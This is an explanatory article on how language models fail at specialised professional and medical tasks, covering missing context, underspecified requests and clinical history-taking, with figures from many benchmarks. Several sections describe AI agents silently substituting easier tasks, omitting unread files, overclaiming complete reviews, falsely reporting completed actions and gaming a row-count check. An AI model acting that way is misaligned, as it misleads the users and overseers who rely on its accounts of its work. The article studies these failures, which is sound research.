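# How language models fail at specialised professional tasks: missing context, silent task substitution and repeated correction

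## What does a professional request leave unsaid?

A large language model is a program that generates text and code in response to written instructions. Training on a very large body of text gives it broad knowledge of most subjects people write about, including law, medicine, accounting and programming. Professionals now use these models to review contracts, reconcile accounts and repair software. Much of that work depends on facts, conventions and purposes that the request does not state, which leads to three kinds of failure. The model may do worse work because it lacks context it needs. It may replace the task with an easier one and present the result as what the user asked for. The user then has to correct the work, sometimes more than once.

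Suppose a property lawyer is acting for a client who is about to buy a portfolio of shops. She uploads a folder of forty leases and asks a model to summarise the break clauses, the terms that let a landlord or tenant end a lease early. Thirty-one files contain ordinary text. The other nine are poor scans of old paper leases, and the software around the model cannot extract any words from them. The model returns a neat table headed "Break clauses in the portfolio", with thirty-one rows and no mention of the other nine leases.

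### What the model has to work with

When the lawyer sends her message, the model receives a prompt made up of her words and any standing instructions that the software company or her firm has placed before them. It also has the attached files, the general knowledge from its training and sometimes tools, such as a web search or a program that opens documents. Researchers call a model that uses tools over many steps an agent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes an agent's context as the user's request, the documentation of the tools, and the history of earlier tool calls with their results. Stored memory and retrieved documents can also be part of the context if someone provides them.

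A professional request leaves out what colleagues learn by being in the office. A trainee who sat in on the client call would know why the client wants the summary, but a model has that information only if someone supplies it in the prompt, a file or a memory feature. *Building agents with Skills* (2026), an article by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes that agents often lack important context and "don't automatically learn from repeated tasks". The article promotes Anthropic's own remedy, folders of written guidance that an agent opens when it needs them, so the company has a reason to stress the problem. Even so, Anthropic elsewhere makes a fair comparison between writing such a folder and writing an onboarding guide for a new hire.

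An agent usually has to call a tool to read a file, even one already in its folder, and a file it never opens contributes nothing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, each set small enough to fit into the model's working memory. They counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by that lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Every file in the experiment was readable, unlike the lawyer's nine scans.

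### Four layers of context

Context means everything needed to do the task properly: files, facts, the conventions of the field, the purpose of the work and the standard it must meet. It has four layers, which go missing for different reasons.

Some of what a request leaves unsaid is in files. For the lawyer, these are the forty leases and perhaps a later deed, saved elsewhere by a colleague, that moved one tenant's break date. Finding all the relevant files can be harder than reading them. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent handling an invoice that does not match the purchase order. A standard procedure allows price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers. A procurement policy sends every discrepancy on medical equipment to compliance, whatever the amount. A system manual explains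 where to find the supplier's risk rating, and an internal article adds that at one subsidiary the plant determines which specialist is responsible. An agent given only the procedure could approve a €200 discrepancy on a medical device and cite a genuine rule for doing so.

Professionals usually leave the conventions of their field out of a request. An English property lawyer knows that a right to break often depends on conditions, such as having paid the rent in full, and that a tenant who misses one may lose the right. She therefore expects a summary of break clauses to include conditions and notice periods as well as dates. A model may well have learned this in training, since textbooks discuss it. Local conventions are harder for a model to learn. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), an agent produced 63 technically correct solutions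 to open mathematical problems, but only 13 addressed the intended problem. The rest missed it mostly because nobody had given the agent the source website's definitions.

The purpose of the work determines which parts of it matter, but a request may not state that purpose. A buyer and a landlord could send the same one-line request about the leases on a building's shops. The buyer wants to know how much rent could disappear, so the tenants' rights to leave matter most. The landlord plans to demolish the building, so he needs to know about his own rights to end the leases.

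Unwritten know-how is the hardest kind of context to supply. The senior partner may know that this client reads only the first page, or that one former solicitor always put the break right in a schedule at the back. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes such tacit knowledge as personal, tied to its setting and often difficult to articulate. Asking people recovers some of what nobody wrote down. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent questioned the employees of simulated companies to reconstruct descriptions of database tables. It reached a recall of 94.9%, often without speaking to the employee who first had the knowledge. But those employees already had the descriptions in words. Questioning would recover much less from a partner who cannot say how she spots a badly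 drafted lease.

### Requests that do not settle the task

A request is underspecified when it and the material supplied with it leave open which of several results the user wants. Underspecification differs from ambiguity, as She and colleagues point out, because it depends on the situation as well as the words. For example, "Summarise the break clauses" leaves open whose rights the lawyer cares about, but it is no longer underspecified if the folder also contains the client's email about rental income.

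People leave things out even when they have the full instruction at hand. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat window and included every detail only 34% of the time.

Leaving requirements unstated often does no harm, because the model meets them anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. Many professional requirements are conditional: a lease summary needs an urgent warning only if a notice deadline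 is close. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and newer ones probably do better. Still, a good default cannot easily cover a case that arises rarely and for local reasons. Stating every requirement can also reduce accuracy, which could fall by 19% in the experiment as requirements were added to the prompts.

When a model notices a gap, it can let the user know in two ways that there is a choice to make. It can ask a clarifying question before or during the work, such as "Do you need the landlords' rights as well as the tenants'?" Or it can make a stated assumption, filling the gap with its own choice and telling the user so, for example "I have covered only the tenants' rights."

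### When a different task comes back

Silent task substitution means doing a different, usually easier, task than the one requested and presenting the result as the requested one. The lawyer asked for the break clauses in forty leases. The model summarised the leases it could read, which is an easier task, and delivered the result under a title that covers them all. A piece of work counts as silent substitution if it meets three conditions:

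1. The delivered task differs from the requested one.
2. The difference matters to the user.
3. The delivery does not disclose the difference.

Variations on the lease example show where the line falls.

| What the lawyer receives | Different task? | Matters to her? | Undisclosed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 leases, presented as the portfolio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent substitution |
| All 40 leases, one notice period misread | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary error |
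| All 40 leases, one break date that no lease contains | No | Yes | Yes | Invented fact |
| A message that nine files are unreadable, and no table | Yes | Yes | No | Open refusal |
| Tenants' rights only, with a note that says so | Yes | Perhaps | No | Stated assumption |
| 38 leases, because two files were duplicates | Yes | No | Yes | Harmless difference |

In an ordinary error, the model attempts the right task and fails. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user works with a coding agent, similarly separates technical bugs, where the agent understood the requirement but its code failed, from misinterpretations and bad assumptions. It has another label for requirements that the agent never received. When a requirement is missing in this way, a lawyer can get the wrong summary even though the model followed its instructions perfectly.

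Invented facts can overlap with substitution. If a model reads a lease but invents a date, it is still doing the right task, but if it fills in nine rows for leases it never read, it has replaced reading with writing something plausible, and the invented rows hide the replacement. Comparing the work reported with the work done separates the two cases. Smyth and colleagues base their measure on this comparison, checking an agent's account of its review against its own tool records, whereas researchers usually judge invented facts against the source text or the outside world. Neither their method nor the three conditions require a guess about intent.

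Smyth and colleagues classify incomplete reviews by how much the agent discloses. In an admission, the agent reveals the gap. In an omission, it leaves the gap unmentioned, and in an explicit overclaim, it falsely claims to have read everything. The thirty-one-row table is an omission. The lawyer could discover the gap by counting rows, but the model did not disclose it. A covering note that said "I reviewed all forty leases" would make the same table an overclaim.

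An outsider often finds it hardest to judge whether the difference matters, because that depends on a purpose the request may not state. If the nine scanned leases had all expired, a buyer interested in future rent would lose nothing. Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by planting one to four defects in each set of files before the agents start. An agent that claims a complete review and misses a planted defect has concealed something that matters.

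Three more terms describe related problems. False success is a claim that a task is complete when the files, records or system show that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a booking and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either. If the agent admitted that it could not make the change, the failure would not be a false success. False success often accompanies substitution, as it would with the note about forty leases, but it also occurs alone. For example, the model might summarise every lease correctly and then claim to have saved the table in a client folder that is still empty.

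Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording or scoring rule of a task without achieving what the user intended. Suppose the law firm runs a script that accepts any table with forty rows. A model would pass even if it wrote "no break clause found" beside each unreadable lease.

A correction is a user's message saying that delivered work is wrong, incomplete or not what the user asked for. The lawyer, for example, would point out that the folder contains forty leases and the table covers thirty-one. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, distinguishes corrections from other kinds of pushback, such as rejecting the work, interrupting the agent or changing the approach. Unless someone saves the correction where the model can access it later, the lawyer may have to repeat it with the next portfolio.

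### How researchers measure these failures

Most of the evidence comes from expert grading, checks on the final state of a system, and logs of real use. For expert grading, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked specialists to rank unlabelled work by models and professionals. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work, though some published figures add ties. Each comparison took over an hour on average, graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they may have recognised some models by their style. A final-state check compares the system after the agent has finished with the state that correct work would leave, so the agent gets no credit for merely claiming success. But the check ignores how the agent got there. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks,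 in 27–78% of the successes reported on one benchmark. Logs record what people do with their own work, but they don't cover everyone. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had opted into public logging, and used a language model to label the messages. They warn that users who keep more of an agent's code may be checking it less. Users' complaints also miss most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and in 79% of those with a failure the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The share fell to 50% in conversations with more than one turn. One of the most common types of failure, which they call the silent mismatch, closely resembles the lawyer's table. The system addresses a different goal from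 the user's, and the answer is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it.

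## How much worse is the work when context is missing?

Researchers measure the effect of missing context by taking a task with complete instructions, removing some of them and comparing the results. The property lawyer could do the same by writing out full instructions for summarising her forty leases (whose break rights matter, which conditions to include, where to save the table), then deleting one detail and checking whether the model still produces a summary she can use.

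### Professional tasks with shorter prompts

OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind on GDPval, a benchmark in which specialists rank unlabelled work by models and professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues built its full set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average and based them on work from their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product made by a professional. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In the first results, which covered 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals' work.

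GDPval's requests are clearer than most requests at work. Human reviewers went over each task five times on average, with revisions between rounds. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they put the full context in the prompt, whereas in real life people often have to work out what the task is. They also left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. A GDPval score therefore measures a model's work after someone else has specified the task, and the paper's estimates of how much time and money models could save have the same limit.

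To test a model without that help, the researchers wrote shorter prompts, which averaged 42% of the original length. These left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and detailed formatting expectations. GPT-5 did the tasks again, and human experts graded the results. Its work was worse, and the researchers say it struggled to figure out the missing context.

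Patwardhan and colleagues do not state the size of the loss in their text, and the experiment's win rates do not match those in their main results because it used an earlier version of the task set. They also removed several kinds of information at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A spreadsheet could lose a comparison because the model took figures from the wrong column or because it chose an ugly layout, and a client would care far more about the first. Layout may well have played a part, since GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors even with the full prompts.

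### Removing one detail at a time

In *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI removed only one or two details from each task, which makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. A long-horizon task is one that takes an agent dozens or hundreds of steps. The researchers started from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, SWE-Bench Pro requires repairs to real code, and MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can choose and use tools from many different services. They kept only tasks that agents could already do, at least in part.

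A language model first reads the full instructions and marks the pieces that could be removed. It labels each as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (a rule, threshold or method), an input (where the data is) or context. Pu and colleagues use "context" narrowly, for jargon, business rules and other background.

The model then gives each piece two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. For criticality, it estimates how badly the task goes if the agent uses the wrong value, and for guessability, it estimates whether the agent could recover the right one. The piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). For example, if the task fails without the right output filename and only the user knows that name, its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

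These scores are only predictions. In one payroll task, the original request tells the agent to use an attendance file and a list of pay rates to calculate each employee's total earnings. The cut version omits the calculation but still asks for a spreadsheet with a column called "Total Earnings", from which an alert reader could guess the missing step. So Pu and colleagues ran agents on each cut version several times and sorted the gaps by what happened:

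- An **outcome-critical** gap makes every attempt fail.
- A **divergent** gap lets some attempts succeed, but the attempts end in different states.
- A **benign** gap does no harm, because the agents reliably supply the missing information themselves.

They discarded cuts that turned the task into a different but valid one. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", an agent can carry out the new request exactly and still fail the original check.

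The final set contains 285 cut versions. The table shows the average success rate of the models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passes, so a user who runs each task once would see lower rates.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, but agent can ask a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
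| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

These averages depend on the mix of gaps that the researchers chose, so the results for each type of gap are more informative. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions have outcome-critical gaps, compared with 31 of the 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task when it had full instructions. Its success rate fell to 90% with benign gaps, 73% with divergent ones and 14% with outcome-critical ones. It also fell as the number of gaps rose, from 60.5% with one detail removed to 38.7% with two.

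Access to the simulated user, another language model that had the original instructions, raised Opus 4.5's success on outcome-critical gaps from 14% to 70%, so most of that loss came from the missing information. The agents had some help, though, because their standing instructions warned them that the task might lack critical information, and few people give a model that warning when they leave something out.

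On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when Pu and colleagues deleted a detail, but on only 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase. One task originally gave the exact code for a sky-blue heading, and the vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue". They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, whereas a deletion may be easier to notice.

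### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ambiguous information with missing information in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing agent benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. "Context" here means the inputs, sources and tools the task needs, and the constraints are mostly rules about what the agent may open.

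In one task, for example, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal begins "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal names the file and some forbidden sources, but has no instruction about what to produce. In a sales task, the full version identifies the authoritative data. In the ambiguous-context version, the agent must choose among the available sources, and the missing-context version also omits the instructions for submitting the report.

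Huang and colleagues tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in 20,160 runs. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it sees. They checked separately whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it obeyed the intended rules, and counted a run as a success only if the agent did both.

| Information gap | Finished the task | Success | Loss in success (points) | Estimated success if agents' questions got answers |
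|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 51.6 | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 64.0 | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 48.7 | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 57.1 | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 42.8 | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 76.5 | 3.2% |

Agents with an unclear goal mostly obeyed the rules but left the task unfinished. Agents with unclear context searched more. When the context was ambiguous, they used about 69% more tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and still succeeded much less often. Agents with missing constraints finished as often as fully informed ones, but broke a rule every time they finished. This failure is the hardest for a user to spot because the work itself can be correct. If nobody tells a model that one of the lawyer's files is confidential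 to another client, it may open that file and still return an accurate table.

The result of zero for missing constraints partly reflects how the researchers wrote the tasks. In one scheduling task, the full version describes a tool as unnecessary for the job and as exposing protected credentials. The missing-constraint version describes the same tool as providing the validation packet, and the request tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The scorer still counts opening the packet as a violation. The result shows that agents do not follow rules they have no way of knowing, which is worth measuring, but it is weak evidence of carelessness.

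Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information for all three kinds of gap. This appears to contradict Pu and colleagues, but the two studies mean different things by an unclear request. When Pu and colleagues replace a colour code with "a specific shade of blue", the code is missing and the vague phrase only makes that less obvious. The ambiguous versions in AM-Bench often keep the right answer as one of several possibilities, so an agent can sometimes choose it.

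Performance with complete instructions was also a poor guide to performance with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were slightly ahead of the other models with full information, but they came last across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 24.8%. A firm that chose its model from a benchmark such as GDPval could pick one that does badly with the short requests its staff write.

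### How much would answers recover?

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so a run in which an agent sensibly stopped to ask counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have scored with replies. They replaced the result of any run that contained a request for information with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task, and left other runs unchanged. For example, an agent that asks what to produce and then stops scores 0. If the same model and harness succeeded in two of three runs with full instructions, the estimate changes that score to 2/3.

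On this basis, success rises by about 15 points for goal gaps, 8 for context gaps and 3 for constraint gaps. It rises most for missing goals, by 24.1 points, and becomes higher than for ambiguous goals. Success is 33.7 points lower when constraints are missing than when they are ambiguous, and answers are estimated to narrow that difference by only 0.1 points.

The estimated gain for constraints is small because agents asked for information in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. In the runs where they asked, the estimate rises by about 65 points. Actual gains could be lower, since the method assumes the agent gets a complete answer and ignores any rule it broke before asking.

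### Which gaps can an agent close by itself?

An agent can fill a gap without help if the information is somewhere it can look, or if an ordinary assumption is right. The guessability scale in LHAW distinguishes these gaps from ones the agent can't fill alone. The lawyer's model can find the leases by listing a folder's contents, and it might find an email there showing that the client is the buyer. But if she wants the table saved under a name that appears nowhere in the files, she has to tell the model that name.

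Results on SWE-Bench Pro fit this pattern. When Pu and colleagues removed information about inputs, such as where the relevant files were, the four models tested there succeeded on 78% to 91% of tasks. When part of the goal was removed, the models succeeded on 57% to 64%. An agent can search a code repository for a file, but it may not find out there how the user wants the repaired program to behave. On MCP-Atlas, by contrast, missing inputs hurt performance about as much as missing goals. A likely reason is that an input there can be a particular record or account, and an agent cannot tell by searching which one the user had in mind.

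Models can sometimes fill gaps in a request correctly by making ordinary assumptions. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly answered 33% of queries that lacked necessary information. Asked how "the stock" is performing today, for instance, a model may assume that the user means the S&P 500, an American share index. That may well be right, but not if the user has just been discussing one company. Yang and colleagues found that models' handling of unstated requirements was more likely to get worse after a model update, so a short prompt that works today may fail with the next version.

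Searching can also lead an agent to the wrong source. AM-Bench plants plausible alternatives near the right source, such as similar files and archived data. Huang and colleagues examined one combination of model and harness more closely and found that the agent consulted a distracting source in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied the same problem in 69 families of tasks in DevOps, the work of deploying and running software, and varied how clearly the request stated the user's intent, the target of the action and how far its effects should reach. Unclear targets accounted for most of the cases in which an agent acted on the wrong thing.

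A missing constraint is different because an agent can finish the task without noticing that anything is missing, and the files may give no hint that a rule exists. When an agent doesn't know which file to use, it has to choose one before it can continue, which gives it a reason to search or ask.

Missing context can also make a report worse in ways that checking its citations would not reveal. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from the questions they gave to deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The reports met the original need less well, but the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before.

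All these experiments remove information that somebody had already written down, so they provide much less evidence about local customs and unwritten know-how. LHAW's narrow category of context comes closest, and removing it from MCP-Atlas tasks had little effect, with Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeding 91.7% of the time. But that figure is based on about a dozen cases, and none came from TheAgentCompany, the benchmark that most resembles an office. Models can also learn business jargon in training, but not the habits of one firm's clients.

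### Would a person do better with the same short prompt?

A person would also do worse with less information, so a drop in a model's score does not by itself show a weakness specific to models. If a request only named a file, no professional could tell that they were meant to count its lines. Even the best possible worker would fail many tasks that lack information critical to the outcome, unless they could ask for it.

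Neither Pu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues gave the shortened instructions to people, and no professional redid the GDPval tasks from the shorter prompts. The three studies therefore show how much worse models did without the missing information, but not how much of that loss a competent person would have avoided.

The closest thing to a human comparison is a simple building exercise in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026). Three models and a group of people followed instructions and rated how certain they were, and both were less certain when a detail was missing. When the speaker relied on listeners to fill the gap with the natural reading, the models did so in 88.8% to 98% of cases. In human data the paper cites from exercises with an inconsistent speaker, some people kept the natural reading with less confidence, while others began to vary their interpretations. None of these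 exercises involved professional work, where the missing detail may be a client's purpose or a firm's rules.

A fair test would give professionals and models the same short request, files and chance to ask questions, then count how often each delivered the wrong thing without warning. It would still leave out what a trainee learns by being in the office. A lawyer deciding whom to give the leases to is choosing between a model with a one-line prompt and a trainee who has that background.

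## What does missing context do in medicine and law?

In medicine and law, one fact about the patient or client can reverse the right answer. Often only that person knows it, so an agent cannot find it by searching files, as it could a lease. Doctors learn such facts by taking a history, and solicitors by interviewing the client.

### "What should I take for a headache?"

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an example of a request that is clear but cannot be answered safely, because the right reply changes if the person is pregnant, has liver disease or takes an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces blood clotting.

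In a hypothetical case, a man who takes the anticoagulant warfarin asks a model which painkiller to take but doesn't mention the warfarin. A model that answers immediately has to make assumptions about the patient, and the obvious default is a healthy adult who takes no other medicines. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for that adult, but it raises this man's risk of serious bleeding. He is unlikely to notice the problem because the advice is right for most people.

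Abbasian and colleagues hid about half of each patient's symptoms in 1,034 synthetic records, keeping only cases in which the remaining symptoms fitted several diagnoses. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models named the exact diagnosis in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases. Having the model rephrase the question first did not help, because rephrasing adds no facts. When a separate program asked a simulated patient follow-up questions and passed on the answers, the same models scored between 57.7% and 71.1%.

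The gap was much smaller for the broad type of illness, which the models got right in at least 74.7% of cases without any questions. Three similar respiratory infections (viral sinusitis, viral pharyngitis and acute bronchitis) made up 67.8% of the cases, and a program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29.0%. Patients with any of the three would often get much the same advice, so the scores for exact diagnosis exaggerate the likely harm.

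### From written cases to conversations

Exam-style tests of medical models usually present the whole case at once. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) instead made models ask for the facts. They used 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from a set of US medical licensing questions. A second language model read each case and played the patient, answering in everyday language. One case describes a man in intensive care with sepsis and fevers who was wrapped tightly in blankets when a rash appeared. In the conversation, the patient at first mentions only a sudden blistering rash on his chest and arms, and the model being tested has to ask about the rest.

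All four models did worse in conversation. GPT-4 was the best of them:

| What GPT-4 received | Correct, with four answers to choose from | Correct, with no answers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The complete written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A one-paragraph summary of what the patient revealed | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The conversation itself | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

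The summary contains only what came out in the conversation, so comparing it with the other rows separates the effect of missing facts from the difficulty of piecing together scattered answers. With answer choices, GPT-4 lost 15.1 points between the written case and the summary, and another 4.2 between the summary and the conversation. Most of the loss therefore came from missing facts. Harvard Medical School's account of the work also reports that the models often missed critical information while taking a history.

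Questions alone could not have recovered some of those facts. The written case about the rash also records that the blisters broke only under firmer pressure, which a doctor learns by touching them.

Other exam-like tests found similar drops in accuracy. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 69% of diagnoses right when it had full information and 35% when it had to gather the facts in a simulated oral exam. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* made the same comparison with neurosurgery board questions and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

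But conversation does not always lower accuracy. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models answered 1,273 licensing-exam cases, and each scored within 6 points of its written-case result when it talked to an ordinary simulated patient. Accuracy fell markedly only when the simulated patients had cognitive biases that affected the consultation. Johri and colleagues took most of their cases from the same family of exam questions, so the cases probably do not explain the different results. The models and the simulated patients differed between the studies, and a model's task is easier when the patient volunteers more information.

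The complete written case is also an easy baseline. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) finds that diagnosis is much easier from case text than from the structured information available when a patient arrives, even after filters remove the name of the disease. A discharge summary, for example, is written by someone who already knows how the case ended. Some of the drop in performance from written case to conversation may therefore come from losing hindsight. The paper does not determine how much, because a doctor could have obtained some of the same facts at the bedside.

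### Deciding, asking or handing over

A model with a partial record can give a diagnosis, ask for more information or pass the case to a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models this choice on 50 synthetic cases. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence, without telling it how much was still hidden. A model that asked could pick one item from a list of the hidden evidence, and then had to give a diagnosis or pass the case on.

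In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same action. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of it, and still did so in 50% when it had all of it. GPT 5.6 Terra handed cases over more often than Gemini did. A hospital that swapped one model for another would therefore change how often its software gives a diagnosis without all the evidence.

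Yang and Wu found no clear benefit from letting Qwen choose which missing facts to request, compared with drawing them at random from the same list. Qwen went on to give a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after its own choice and 57.1% after a random one, a difference they treat as inconclusive, and its own choices did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. A real consultation is harder because the doctor has no list of missing facts to choose from. Yang and Wu cite an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

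Abbasian and colleagues got much larger gains from asking questions, but their program chose the questions by a fixed method. It used a database of diseases and symptoms to find the question whose answer would best separate the remaining diagnoses, and it could ask repeatedly. The large gain shows how much the answers help, but it gives little evidence about whether a model would ask the right questions unprompted.

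### What the advice leaves out

Medical advice can also be incomplete for reasons other than missing facts. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used real electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They rebuilt 100 of these as new cases so that nobody could recognise the patients. Doctors, including specialists, then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

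The researchers tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

Missing patient history does not explain most of these omissions, because the researchers had added clarifying details to cases that lacked them. Some may have occurred because the prompt didn't say how complete the advice should be. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the request, and general models did better when the prompt encouraged completeness. The same prompt made the clinical tools do worse, probably because their makers had already given them suitable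 instructions. The automatic grader was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the advice only implied it.

Extra details can also cause errors. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an addition to the patient's medical history. All the models did worse on the altered versions. A fuller record therefore helps only if the model can tell which parts matter.

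Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians in the United States wrote management plans for the same cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those using conventional resources, but lower than many of the AI systems working alone. These physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. They also caught things the model missed, and a plan that combined both sets of recommendations would have scored higher than either.

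*IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions with a preregistered analysis plan, also found that all six models scored worse for harm through omission than for harmful advice. However, a version of Claude Opus did the scoring, and Opus was also one of the six models, so this evidence is weaker than the ratings by Wu's specialists.

### How well do recent systems do?

OpenAI reports that its model outscored doctors on HealthBench Professional, the company's benchmark of 525 tasks that doctors helped to write and score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while answers written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses.

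Still, a clinician who types a question has usually examined the patient and decided which facts matter. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a system built for this benchmark, counts only 115 tasks in which the user refines the question in a second message. As with GDPval, the score mostly measures work done after a professional has supplied the context.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses to representative health conversations and found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models and physicians did. The text of the article does not give the rates. The physicians compared with the model were replying to text conversations, which is far from their usual work in a clinic, where a doctor can ask ten short questions in a minute.

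Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product launched in January 2026, on written cases rather than real patients. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the product. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but missed some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

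The odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times higher when a case played down the symptoms. Patients do play down their symptoms, so a model needs to question a patient's account as well as fill in what is missing. The evaluation predates OpenAI's article about GPT-5.5 Instant, and newer versions may do better.

Tests of language models in working clinics are scarce, according to *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*. In that study, a DeepSeek-R1 agent took histories from 176 outpatients with vertigo or dizziness at five centres in China, while nurses helped them use a tablet. Even there, the agent received no findings from physical examinations or medical tests.

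### Which country's law?

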